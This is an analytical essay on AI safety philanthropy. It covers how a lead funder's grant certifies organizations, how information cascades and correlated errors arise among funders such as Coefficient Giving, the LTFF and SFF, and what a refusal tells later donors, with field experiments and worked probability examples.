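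They also report a test from December 2017 on the website of Charity Navigator, which rates charities. The Gates Foundation had picked organizations fighting child malnutrition. Some visitors saw a link to them that named the foundation, and others saw a link that didn't mention who had picked them. The link naming Gates raised 1.6 cents per visitor instead of 0.7 cents, but it didn't lead more people to give. The site had about a million visitors during the test, and only about 80 donated. The average gift was about $213 in the Gates group and $90 in the other, and a few large gifts could explain much of that gap.

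The experiments show that a famous funder's name can bring in money, though the reason is less clear. Karlan and List think donors took the name as evidence of quality, but they don't rule out that donors gave because a celebrity's name caught their attention or because they wanted to imitate a celebrity.

### Copying someone who knows more

*After you* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment with 144 students at the University of Nottingham. The students played in anonymous pairs, so a player's fame couldn't affect the results. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute to a shared project, and each contribution paid both players 0, 30 or 60 pence, with the three amounts about equally likely. Only one player in each pair knew the amount before deciding.

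If the amount is 30 pence, the informed player loses 10 pence by contributing alone. But if her partner copies her, each ends up with 60 pence instead of 40. So if she expects him to copy her, she should contribute when the amount is 30 or 60, and keep her money when it is 0. Her partner can work this out, so when he sees her contribute, he knows that his own contribution will pay him 30 or 60 pence. The average is 45, which is better than keeping 40, so it makes sense for him to copy her even though he can't tell a middling project from an excellent one.

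The students mostly did this. In one version, each pair voted on whether to reveal the informed player's choice, and 81% of pairs agreed to reveal it. The uninformed players then contributed 85% of the time after seeing a contribution and 4% of the time after seeing their partner keep the money. When the amount was 30 pence, 80% of informed players contributed when their partner could see their choice, but only 7% did when the partner couldn't.

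Potters and colleagues think that the students were learning from each other's choices, rather than that the second player was returning a favour. The researchers base this on an earlier experiment of theirs, in which revealing the first contribution had little effect when both players already knew what the project was worth.

A contribution did nothing to improve the project, so the experiment separates certification from money well. But the uninformed students knew that their partner had the right answer and would share the result. A donor who follows Coefficient in funding a new AI safety organization has to guess how much Coefficient knows and whether it wants the same things.

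### Random first donations

Donors also follow earlier gifts that contain no information about quality. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) picked 200 new projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that nobody had funded yet and donated to 100 of them at random. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes their finding that 70% of the projects with a random donation later attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of the rest. The projects with a random donation received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others.

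Because the researchers chose recipients at random, selection can't explain the difference. Money probably doesn't explain it either. In a follow-up with funding goals of up to $5,000, 74% of projects that received 1% of their goal from one donor, at most $50, attracted someone else. So did 87% of those that received 4% from four donors and 32% of a control group that received nothing. Going from no donors to one made a large difference, but the difference between one and four was too small to rule out chance.

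These donors weren't well known, so the experiment doesn't show what a trusted funder's name adds. Later backers may have taken the donation as a sign of quality, or they may not have wanted to be first. In Quartz's *To jumpstart your favorite cause help early*, van de Rijt advises people who want to help a cause to make modest, visible gifts to several charities, because the first success matters most. The same finding gives lead funders a reason for caution, because if other donors respond to a first grant regardless of how carefully the funder chose it, a careless grant will attract money too.

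The effect also varies a lot between settings. The 2014 experiment included 200 online petitions, and early signatures from the researchers had no significant effect on later signing. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated this part with 400 more closely matched petitions in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* and found a small effect.

### When the money pays for proof

Kickstarter backers and people who answer charity letters usually give small sums and have little reason to investigate. Venture capitalists invest much more and question the founders first. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studied how venture capitalists respond to US Department of Energy grants to small technology companies.

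In each competition, officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will receive a grant, which a separate office decides. The average competition has about ten applicants and fewer than two winners. If there is money for two grants, the company in second place wins and the company in third place doesn't, though the two may be almost equally good and both would have won if there had been money for three.

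Howell used a regression discontinuity design to compare companies on either side of the cut-off across many competitions. This involves plotting a later outcome against rank, allowing for any gradual trend, and looking for a sudden jump at the cut-off. Better companies may rank higher, but quality shouldn't jump at a cut-off that depends on the budget, so if the outcome jumps there, the grant probably caused it. The method is less informative about companies far from the cut-off, such as an outstanding applicant that every investor wanted anyway.

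A first-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. This increase combines the effects of money and certification, because winners received the money and investors could see that they had won.

To separate the effect of the funder's name from that of its money, Howell used the officials' rankings of applicants, which investors never see. Among winners and among losers, rank barely predicted whether a company raised venture capital, but the chance jumped at the cut-off between the two groups. If the officials could recognize promising companies, higher-ranked ones should have done better within each group, so an investor who knew these results would have had no reason to treat the grant as evidence of quality. Howell also interviewed about thirty investors, and nearly all said the grants had little or no signal value, although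 a few saw a small positive sign.

Winners of the first grant, worth $150,000, could then apply for a second grant of $1 million. The second grant should have attracted more investment if investors valued certification, since its winners had passed another round of selection, or if companies simply needed more cash. Howell found that it had no consistent effect on venture capital, and she concluded that the first grant worked mainly by letting companies build and test something. One winner, Oscilla Power, received a grant in May 2011 to test equipment for generating electricity from ocean waves. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive said the test results had helped but the grant had no value as certification. Winners of the first grant also produced about 2.7 times as many patents within three years as similar companies that lost.

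A simplified version of Howell's model shows why the distinction matters. An investor combines what they know about companies in general with what they can see of this one:

expected quality = (1 − α) × average quality + α × observed quality

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the investor can trust what they see. It equals the variance of true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. Suppose the average company scores 40 out of 100, α is 0.25, and a company's pitch makes it look like an 80. The investor expects a true score of 50. If a grant convinces the investor that grantees average 50, the estimate rises to 57.5. If the company instead uses the money to run a convincing test that raises α to 0.75, the estimate rises to 70.

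For a company that looks like a 20, the investor's estimate starts at 35. Certification raises it to 42.5, but a more reliable test lowers it to 25. In this model, a respected name raises the estimate for every grantee, while better evidence raises it only for strong grantees and lowers it for weak ones.

Howell doesn't rule out certification, and there are two reasons to keep it in mind. First, the ranking test shows what investors should have learned from a grant, but the Kickstarter experiment showed that people don't always respond only to useful information. Second, the evidence from the second grant is incomplete because 37% of first-stage winners never applied for it. Of these companies, 19% had received venture capital within two years, compared with 8 to 9% of those that did apply, so the applicants didn't include many of the companies that investors liked best. In NBER's *Mechanisms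 and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell blamed this partly on eligibility rules, which excluded companies that had changed their strategy or were mostly owned by investors.

Santoleri, Mina and colleagues (2022) could test certification more directly in *The Causal Effects of R&D Grants*. They studied a European program that gave small companies between €0.5 million and €2.5 million. Four experts scored each proposal independently, and any proposal with at least 12 points out of 15 qualified. The program funded the highest-ranked qualifying proposals until its money ran out. Only 4% of applicants later attracted private equity, but winning a grant raised a company's chance of doing so by 7 to 12 percentage points.

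The program gave companies that qualified but received no money a certificate called the Seal of Excellence to help them find other funding. Santoleri and colleagues compared companies that narrowly earned the seal with companies that narrowly missed it. They found no reliable improvement in patents, investment, private equity, growth or survival. Revenue rose in one version of the analysis, but the result disappeared when the researchers changed how close to the cutoff a company had to be to be included.

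An investor might have ignored the seal because it showed that the company had failed to win a grant. The seal was also less exclusive than a grant. In an average competition, about 36% of applicants received a seal and only 7% received a grant. Santoleri and colleagues agree that a grant may send a stronger signal. Their evidence that the money mattered more is indirect. Larger grants had larger effects, and the companies that attracted investors were mainly those that had obtained patents after the competition.

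### What this means for AI safety

None of these experiments involved AI safety organizations. Some AI safety donors resemble the people who received TechnoServe's letters, and others resemble venture capitalists.

A wealthy donor new to the field may recognize Coefficient's name and little else, and has good reason to follow someone they trust. Longview's staff can interview a founder and call former colleagues. A first grant from Coefficient should therefore influence new donors more than Longview, although Longview may still consider what Coefficient knows.

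A funder's certification probably matters more in AI safety than the evidence from start-ups suggests. Investors can check much of what a company achieves, such as whether a wave-energy device produces electricity. An AI safety organization can't show that it has made a catastrophe less likely, so later donors have more reason to care who backed it. These donors also want roughly what Coefficient wants, whereas investors want profits and the Department of Energy was looking for good technology as well.

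Grant money can still pay for work that gives other donors some evidence about a group. Coefficient's first grant helped MATS run programs, and other donors could then see who took part and where they found jobs. A technical group can publish software for others to try. A policy group that mostly gives private advice has less to show after its first year, so its backers' names are likely to matter more.

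The number of donors also matters. TechnoServe could send tens of thousands of letters and measure a small average effect, but a new AI safety organization may have only five or ten realistic sources of a large grant. A grant from one of them can double the organization's size, and it may close if they all decline. A founder couldn't predict much about their own organization from the average effect of a first grant.

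Some first grants also come with personal help, such as BlueDot's introductions to larger funders. Meeting a larger funder has some value even if that funder has never heard of BlueDot and the grant is small. A comparison of BlueDot's grantees with similar organizations would therefore measure the combined effect of the introductions, the money and the name.

### How funders could find out

An AI safety funder could copy Howell's method by scoring every application, saving the scores, and only then deciding how many to fund. Two years later, researchers would compare how much the organizations just above and just below the cut-off had raised from other donors. They would have to leave out money that the person who financed the first grant gave through another channel. For example, a study of Coefficient's grants would have to subtract Dustin Moskovitz's contribution to SFF's grants.

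Coefficient would be a hard funder to study first, because it often looks for a founder instead of choosing from a ranked list of applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund's old records might include enough applications that were narrowly accepted or refused, if its evaluators scored the ones they refused. Researchers would have to separate new organizations from the many individuals who applied. Funders that still accept general applications, such as SFF and BlueDot, could plan a study before they make their decisions.

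Sample size is a serious problem. If 30% of the organizations just below the line later found another donor, and a grant raised this to 50%, researchers would need about 90 organizations on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an increase from 10% to 19%, like the one Howell found, they would need about 240 on each side. Allowing for differences in score would raise both numbers. Several funders would probably have to combine a few years of records.

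The results could also be misleading. Evaluators talk to each other, and one might tell another funder that a refused organization had only just missed out, which would help that organization and make the grant look less effective. A grantee might also stop fundraising because it had all the money it needed. Low follow-on funding would then be a sign of success, so researchers should record how much each organization was trying to raise. They should also include refused organizations that later closed, since leaving them out would make refusals look less harmful.

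A cut-off study can't separate the effect of the funder's name from the effect of its money. A funder could test this by paying every organization on time but announcing a random half of the grants immediately and the rest six months later. Founders in the delayed group would have to avoid telling other funders who had backed them until the announcement, which is a lot to ask when funders routinely want to know.

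An experiment on the donors would be easier to run. Evaluators at several funders could read descriptions of real but little-known organizations and say how much they would recommend giving to each. Researchers would decide at random whether a description mentioned an existing grant from Coefficient. Thirty evaluators who each read 40 descriptions would produce 1,200 judgments, though judgments by the same person wouldn't be fully independent. A public database like grantmaking.ai could run a similar test with real donations by showing an organization's current funders to only some visitors.

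## How following a lead funder turns into shared error

People use "herding" to mean at least four different things. An outsider might say that funders herded if, for example, Coefficient Giving, Longview and SFF all backed a new policy group and it closed two years later.

Longview may have had doubts about the group but given Coefficient's judgment more weight than its own. Such deference can be sensible even when it turns out badly. SFF may then have set aside its own doubts because two funders had already given. In that case, nobody else learned that Longview and SFF had doubts, and the grants formed an information cascade, a sequence in which each funder sensibly copies earlier choices, so that later choices add no new information.

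The funders may also not have copied each other. All three may have investigated the group themselves but phoned the same former congressional aide, who misjudged it. This would be a correlated error, in which several funders make the same mistake because they share information, advisers, assumptions or constraints. Or they may have judged the group correctly, but their donors all held shares in AI companies and cut their giving when those shares fell.

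Requiring every funder to decide independently would prevent a cascade, but it would not address the shared adviser or the share prices.

### How a cascade starts

Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) describes 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone arrives, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

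That person goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but can tell that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, which leaves the 51%, so she also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, even though their combined tips are overwhelming evidence that B is better.

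If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have gone to B, and so would everyone after him. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people who choose after her a "herd externality". She has no reason to avoid it, because joining the first diner is the best choice for her.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, developed a similar model of people who accept or reject something in turn. Applied to donors, the choice is whether to fund an organization that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Each donor has a private judgment that is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier donors did but not why. A donor who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own judgment.

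1. The first donor gives if she thinks the organization is strong and refuses if she thinks it is weak.
2. The second donor can work out what the first one thought. If he agrees, he does the same. If he disagrees, the two judgments cancel out and he follows his own.
3. If the first two donors both gave, the third donor gives too, even if she privately thinks the organization is weak, because two judgments outweigh one. If both refused, she refuses. If they split, she is in the same position as the first donor and follows her own judgment.
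4. If the third donor copied, the fourth knows that her choice reveals nothing about her opinion. He still has only the first two judgments to go on, so he copies as well, and so does everyone after him.

The first two donors are both right 49% of the time, both wrong 9% of the time, and split 42% of the time. After a split the process starts again, so the eventual cascade is wrong 9 times in 58, or 15.5% of the time. If 11 donors instead voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only 7.8% of the time. Adding more donors to the cascade doesn't help, because on average only the first three or four act on their own judgment. A cascade of 1,000 donors is about as reliable as a majority vote among five independent donors, which would be wrong 16.3% of the time.

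Exactly how often the cascade is wrong depends on what donors do when they have equal reason to give or decline. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that they toss a coin, which makes the cascade wrong about 25% of the time, because a donor who gives may have done so only because of the toss.

Each donor in the cascade still does better by copying. A donor who copies is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for one who relies on their own judgment. Telling a single donor never to follow others would therefore be bad advice, even though later donors would benefit if some people ignored the crowd.

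A long list of backers can also make support look much stronger than it is. If the first two donors gave and 48 others copied them, the 50 grants reflect only two favourable judgments. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this makes cascades fragile. An unfavourable public evaluation would cancel one of the two judgments, even if it was no more accurate than one donor's private opinion. The next donor with doubts would then see equal evidence for and against giving, and would act on those doubts, so an organization could struggle to find another donor even with 50 backers.

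If donors could see earlier donors' opinions as well as their decisions, they would see doubts that nobody had acted on, and enough doubts would eventually end a mistaken cascade. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently or stop learning completely.

Unlike donors in the model, AI safety donors mostly see grants and not refusals, so they may notice two favourable judgments and miss three unfavourable ones. Another difference is that an organization can run out of uses for money, which limits how much a mistaken cascade of grants can waste, though no similar limit applies to a cascade of refusals.

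Grantmakers may also copy each other to look competent to the people they work for. Banerjee deliberately left this motive out of his model, which he contrasts with one by Scharfstein and Stein in which managers imitate each other for this reason. A grantmaker who backs a failed project has less to explain if five respected funders backed it too.

### When one funder knows more than the rest

Coefficient has more staff and better contacts than most donors, so the assumption that all donors judge equally well doesn't fit AI safety well. If Coefficient decides first and is right 90% of the time, a donor who sees it give and privately disagrees should still think the organization has a 79% chance of being strong. The second donor therefore copies Coefficient, as does every donor after that, and they are all wrong whenever Coefficient is, which is 10% of the time.

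The table covers other levels of accuracy for Coefficient, while the other donors are right 70% of the time in every case. In the last column, Coefficient and ten other donors share their private judgments and give Coefficient's the extra weight its accuracy justifies.

| Coefficient is right | Wrong if donors see only earlier choices | Wrong if 11 funders pool their judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 15.5% | 7.8% |
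| 71% | 29% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 5% | 2.8% |

The error rate nearly doubles when Coefficient's accuracy rises from 70% to 71%. At 70%, a second donor who disagrees with Coefficient has equally strong evidence for both choices and acts on his own opinion, which gives the third donor something to learn from. At 71%, the second donor copies Coefficient, and nobody else's opinion affects the outcome. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the phrase "fashion dictator" for a person who gains control of everyone's choices through such a small change. In this example, Coefficient has to be right more than 84.5% of the time for donors who follow it to make fewer mistakes than they would if it were only as accurate as they are.

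Donors also have to guess how accurate Coefficient is. If they believe it is right 90% of the time but the true figure is 75%, they will all copy it and be wrong 25% of the time. With so little feedback in AI safety, they could keep overestimating its accuracy for years.

If the first grant is less decisive, the next donor's own judgment still matters. In the earlier example of 100 organizations, 20 were strong, and a grant raised an organization's chance of being strong from 20% to 60%. Suppose donors give whenever an organization is more likely to be strong than weak. After the grant, a donor with an unfavourable judgment would put the chance at 39% and refuse. But if the next donor has a favourable judgment and gives, the chance rises to 78%. A later donor with an unfavourable judgment would then put it at 60% and still give, so a single follow-on grant is enough to start a cascade.

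Without the first grant, none of these donors would have given anything. Even a donor who liked the organization would have thought it had only a 37% chance of being strong. A field of cautious donors with mediocre judgment may therefore need a lead funder to get any new organization started.

### Why following can be the right choice

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If that many people distribute the $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million. A grantmaker who spends a week repeating a colleague's investigation could have spent it looking at an organization that nobody has examined.

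For example, two evaluators might each have time to investigate 50 of the 100 organizations. Each approves 60% of the strong ones they investigate and 10% of the weak ones. If they divide the list, together they will fund about 12 strong organizations and 8 weak ones.

If both funders investigate the same 50 organizations and fund only those they agree on, 90% of their grants will go to strong organizations, but they will fund fewer than four strong ones. If they fund every organization that either likes, they will fund about eight strong and eight weak ones. They will find the most strong organizations if they divide the work and trust each other's judgment. A second opinion is more valuable when a bad grant could do harm as well as waste money, because having more independent funders also gives a harmful project more chances to go ahead, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

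Investigating is even harder to justify for small donors. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that a donor could hire an analyst to set criteria and run one round of grants for about $50,000. He thought this could make sense for someone with as little as $100,000 to give. That donor would have $50,000 left for grants, so the analyst's choices would have to do twice as much good per dollar to break even. Donors could share an analyst, but they would then all be relying on one person's judgment.

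Another reason to follow a lead funder is that it has private information. A former colleague may tell the funder about a founder's dishonesty only in confidence, and other donors won't learn of it by reading the organization's website more carefully.

Some defenders of centralized grantmaking also argue that outsiders might not understand an expert's reasons even if they heard them. One compared this to chess, where a weak player can't follow a strong player's thinking. But a weak player can tell whom to trust by who wins games, and AI safety grantmakers have no comparable record. Their private information is a good reason to defer to them on whether a founder is honest, but a weaker reason to defer to them on which strategy will prevent a catastrophe.

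### What a second grant adds

A donor who copies Coefficient may be making a good decision, but other people shouldn't count the copied grant as independent evidence in the organization's favor.

Of the 20 organizations that received a first grant in the example, 12 are strong and 8 are weak. Suppose a second funder with the same skill investigates all 20 without knowing about the first grants, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first funder's. It will approve about 7.2 of the strong ones and 0.8 of the weak ones, so an organization with both grants has a 90% chance of being strong. By Bayes' rule, the second grant multiplies the odds that an organization is strong by six again, from 6:4 to 36:4. If the second funder copies the first, all 20 organizations receive both grants, and the chance stays at 60%.

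Outsiders often can't tell whether the second funder copied the first or investigated for itself. If it does each half the time, a second grant raises the chance only to 69%.

Even a careful investigation by the second funder may add very little. Suppose four of the eight weak grantees got their first grants because a well-known adviser recommended them, and the second funder asks the same adviser. It will approve all four of those and, on average, 0.4 of the other four weak grantees and 7.2 of the strong ones. An organization with both grants then has a 62% chance of being strong, barely higher than with one grant. The second funder repeats four of the first funder's mistakes even though it did its own investigation.

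There is only scattered information about how independent AI safety funders are of each other. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker once estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants also applied to Open Philanthropy's programs. At that time, Open Philanthropy had no open call for technical safety research, so the two funders were often looking at different projects, where they could hardly copy each other's decisions.

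SFF and Coefficient overlap more. Muehlhauser has said that many of SFF's latest grantees had already received grants from Coefficient, and that Coefficient was happy to fund them generously. SFF's evaluators may have followed Coefficient or reached the same conclusion themselves. We can't tell which from a list of grants, because good judges who never spoke to each other would also agree fairly often.

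### Following a grant that never came

Some donors have funded projects because they wrongly expected a lead funder to do so. Several told a manager of the LTFF that they had been confident the LTFF would fund certain projects, and had funded them themselves because they could pay more quickly. The manager looked into the projects and found that the LTFF had already rejected some of them, and doubted that others would have met its standard.

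In the cascade model, at least the first donor judges the organization, but these donors relied on a judgment they had imagined. Anyone who later saw their grants could have mistaken them for independent support. Asking the LTFF would have avoided the problem, but a donor who feels sure of the answer has little reason to ask. The LTFF also didn't routinely publish its rejections, partly because its staff worried that other funders would copy those too.

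The story comes from another person at the LTFF, who didn't name the donors or say how many there were. There is no evidence that the projects failed, and the LTFF may have been wrong to reject them. But the donors said they gave because of what they believed the LTFF thought, and they were mistaken about that.

### The people who choose the grants

In 2025, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy looked for a cause of correlated error by studying the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He wasn't neutral, because his group was shutting down for lack of money after several of these funders had turned it down.

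He assessed how many of the staff had experience in political advocacy. He counted someone as an expert only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years and had directly tried to persuade people to adopt a political position. Research on AI policy didn't count. He found one clear expert and five close calls, whom he counted as half an expert each. Ten more people had roughly a year's experience from internships or side projects, and he counted each as 15% of an expert. The total was equivalent to five experts.

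Fifteen other people had mainly done academic-style research. He also counted a share of the people with mixed backgrounds, which brought the total to the equivalent of 19 researchers, or almost four for every advocacy expert. The count included jobs that Longview was still trying to fill.

The weights are rough, but researchers outnumber experts however the five close calls are weighted. Counting all five as full experts gives 15 researchers to 6 experts, and counting none of them gives 15 to 1. In a second count, he found nobody on the five AI safety teams who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but he didn't work on AI.

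The director estimated that the funders made about three research grants for every advocacy grant, and concluded that they preferred research because most of them had been researchers. The staff's similar backgrounds could lead them to overlook the same things, but the census doesn't show that they did. Research may have been the better investment, or more researchers may have applied. A stronger test would compare advocacy groups that several funders had rejected with the research groups that received grants instead, to see whether the advocacy groups achieved more.

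He sent drafts to all five funders a week before publishing. Their staff corrected some facts, but he thought they hadn't answered his main criticism. Open Philanthropy had hired an experienced governance specialist in April 2025, and Longview was advertising for a policy specialist that June.

The head of Lightcone, which runs a conference venue, defended Open Philanthropy. He said it had helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, and regularly consulted people with policy experience. He added that the relevant teams had only about ten people, and that it was hard to find someone with political experience who also met all their other requirements. He said his own organization managed a large property without an architect on its core staff.

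The director replied that most people at CSET and similar places write about policy and don't campaign for it. Another commenter thought employees were more useful than outside advisers, because employees know both the subject and the funder's aims, and a manager can ask more of them. The participants disagreed about how much expertise a funder needs on its staff, and nobody compared the results of grants made with and without it.

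Outside advice can also make funders more alike. One SFF evaluator, explaining a decision on the Center for AI Policy, wrote that they weren't a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. If Longview and Coefficient consult the same few insiders, all three funders could refuse a grant because of one opinion. Open Philanthropy warned in 2016 that its approach could leave many decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforced each other's views. It has since grown a great deal and says its network is broader, but outsiders can't easily check whose advice it takes.

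### When the money comes from the same companies

Funders with completely different opinions can still run short of money at the same time. Suppose an organization has three funders, and each has a 20% chance of withdrawing next year. The chance that all three will withdraw is 0.8% if their reasons are unrelated, but 20% if they would withdraw only because the same companies' shares had fallen.

Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, according to TNW, most of it from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. The next large source of money for AI safety is likely to be people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Alexander Berger's forecast of $40 billion a year from AI fortunes traces back to an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy of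 all kinds. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

That total depends heavily on what the companies are worth. Ransohoff thought annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave away a larger share, but would fall to $18.5 billion if valuations halved and donors still gave 10%. TNW argues that money for scrutinizing AI companies could therefore disappear just when scrutiny was most needed. This would be a serious problem if the shares fell because of a dangerous accident, but if they fell because AI progress had stalled, the need for safety work might fall too.

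Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation", and its existing fortune gives it some protection from a fall in Anthropic's value. He acknowledges that Coefficient works on many of the same issues as the OpenAI Foundation. The two organizations compare notes, and the OpenAI Foundation hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on using AI to prevent disease. These ties help them learn from each other, but may also give them the same blind spots.

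Two donors who became rich at the same AI company can still judge an organization independently, so their grants still have some value as evidence. Their shared source of wealth matters more for the organization's survival. If a founder replaces one large funder with four smaller ones whose giving all depends on Anthropic's share price, the organization could still lose most of its income in a single year.

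## What a refusal tells other donors

When a lead funder hasn't supported an organization, the next donor has to guess why. Linch Zhang (2023) lists four possible reasons in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. Other funders may never have looked at the project, or they may have rejected it for bad reasons, for reasons that don't matter to the next donor, or for good reasons. Zhang, a volunteer and contractor for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), thought new grantmakers would find it hard to tell the four apart.

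Dawn Drescher, who co-founded the funding platform AI Safety Impact Markets, replied to Zhang that she had heard of funders who assumed something was wrong with any project in the LTFF's field that had no LTFF grant. Those funders were treating the lack of a grant as a refusal, although a project without one may never have applied.

### How much a missing grant should count

The earlier example had 100 new organizations, 20 of them strong, and a funder that backs 60% of the strong ones it examines and 10% of the weak ones. This is what a donor could infer about an organization that has no grant:

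| What the donor knows | Strong organizations in the same position | Chance that this one is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| The funder examined it and refused | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| The funder hasn't given, and examines 30% of organizations | 16.4 of 94 | 17% |
| The funder refuses everything in the organization's field | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Two funders examined it separately and both refused | 3.2 of 68 | 5% |
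| One funder examined it and refused, and a second copied the refusal | 8 of 80 | 10% |

A funder that examines every organization rejects 72 weak ones and, by mistake, 8 strong ones. A funder that examines 30 at random backs about 6 and never looks at most of the 94 it doesn't fund, so the lack of a grant from it only slightly lowers the chance that an organization is strong.

The lack of a grant is stronger evidence against a well-known organization, because the funder is more likely to have examined it. If the funder examines 90% of organizations, an organization without a grant has only an 11% chance of being strong, almost as low as after a refusal. Zhang's warning was about projects that a donor hears of through the usual channels, because these projects have probably applied somewhere already. A project found through a private contact is less likely to have applied. Founders also can't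 simply apply to most of the large funders.

Sometimes a funder turns down a whole subject. Open Philanthropy's staff were interested in exploring research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, but Good Ventures didn't plan to fund it, according to *An update from Good Ventures*. Other donors can't learn from that decision whether a particular group working on the question is good.

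Two refusals may also not be independent. In August 2023, Caleb Parikh wrote in a comment on Zhang's post that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had been consulting each other about applicants semi-systematically for about a year. A donor who heard that both had refused an organization might have counted one judgment twice.

Even after a proper examination, a refusal is usually weaker evidence than a grant. In the example, a grant multiplies the odds that an organization is strong by 6, while a refusal divides them by 2.25. The difference is larger for a more selective funder. Suppose it backed only 4 of the 20 strong organizations and 1 of the 80 weak ones. A grant would then raise the chance that an organization is strong from 20% to 80%, but a refusal would lower it only to 17%, because the funder would refuse nearly everyone.

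Refusals can also go out of date. Niki Kotsenko, another commenter, pointed out that a founder may have improved a bad proposal since the last funder saw it. The funder may also have liked the proposal but run out of money.

### What the LTFF turned down

Zhang described several refusals, most of them from his own work at the LTFF. He changed details and merged some cases to protect the applicants. He also picked cases that were interesting or involved possible harm, so they aren't a representative sample.

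In some cases, the fund had asked an expert. An academic wanted money for what the application called a new line of research, in an area nobody at the LTFF knew. Zhang found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who told him it was a common line of inquiry there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from the viewpoint of a discipline the field rarely draws on. An acquaintance of Zhang's in that discipline, who didn't know the exact subfield, said the applicant's published work lacked rigor.

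Other applicants had a history with the fund. One had received a research grant but neither produced results nor explained why. Others had produced mediocre results, which Zhang thought might be the most common reason for refusal on his list.

The fund also had information about people that it couldn't easily publish. Another grantmaker warned Zhang of serious doubts about a project leader's competence in a sensitive field. In a different case, a colleague had heard rumours about an applicant. Zhang investigated and found enough problems with the person's integrity or character that he wouldn't recommend a grant. His examples of such problems were credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data, harm to colleagues and broken contracts.

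In a contrasting case, Zhang noticed a few minor warning signs in an applicant's history. While he was trying to look into them, he learned that another grantmaker had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. He followed up later and was reasonably sure that none of his worries had come true. He presents this as an example of how too much caution can do harm. If the other grantmaker had heard about his doubts and deferred to them, the applicant might have received nothing.

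Many of the projects on Zhang's list later found money elsewhere. He reports what the LTFF knew when it refused them but not how they turned out, so readers can't tell how often it was right. He also notes that funders reject most projects simply because they don't expect the results to justify the cost. Another donor could reasonably disagree with that judgment.

The LTFF had reasons to keep its refusals private besides the worry that other funders would copy them. Some of its information was confidential, and writing up a refusal took time and could look like an attack on someone with less power. Zhang also thought that public criticism could discourage good applicants. Applicants didn't usually get detailed reasons either. Zhang once wrote fairly elaborate feedback for an applicant, but someone persuaded him not to send it. So a founder who tells a new donor that they don't know why the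 LTFF refused them may well be telling the truth.

Zhang thought funders should tell each other what they couldn't find out alone, such as doubts about an applicant's character or an expert's opinion that the work isn't new. He thought they shouldn't pass on that a proposal fell below their own threshold, or their opinion of published research that the other funder is able to judge. A commenter called Yellow objected that most of the arguments against publishing reasons also applied to circulating them privately. Yellow wanted funders to expose plagiarism and faked data in public, and to make most other judgments independently.

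### Adverse selection and the winner's curse

Projects still looking for money tend to be worse than average because better-informed funders have turned them down. This adverse selection can matter even before anyone has refused. Suppose a donor is considering an organization that has a 20% chance of being strong and that Coefficient Giving will examine next month. If Coefficient approves, it will pay the whole cost, and the donor's money will have made little difference. If Coefficient refuses, the donor's money will matter, but the organization will have only a 10% chance of being strong. The relevant chance for the donor's decision today is therefore 10%, not 20%.

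Zach Stein-Perlman made this argument in March 2026 in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a post addressed to a new grantmaker. He attributed most of the problem to the winner's curse, in which whoever values an uncertain thing most tends to have overestimated it. The name comes from auctions. A winning bidder may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

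The winner's curse can arise even when all funders are equally well informed. Suppose a project would do $100,000 worth of good, and funders' estimates of its value follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $20,000. A single funder's estimate is right on average, but the highest of five independent estimates averages $123,000. If the project costs $115,000, a single funder would wrongly think it worth the money 23% of the time, but at least one of the five would do so 72% of the time.

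Stein-Perlman's main advice was to ask the grantmakers and experts who might know something. He acknowledged that this doesn't always work, because part of their reasoning may be secret or take too long to explain. He also warned donors not to give people a reason to hold back a project until it is urgent. A donor with only two days to decide can't find out much about which other funders turned the project down.

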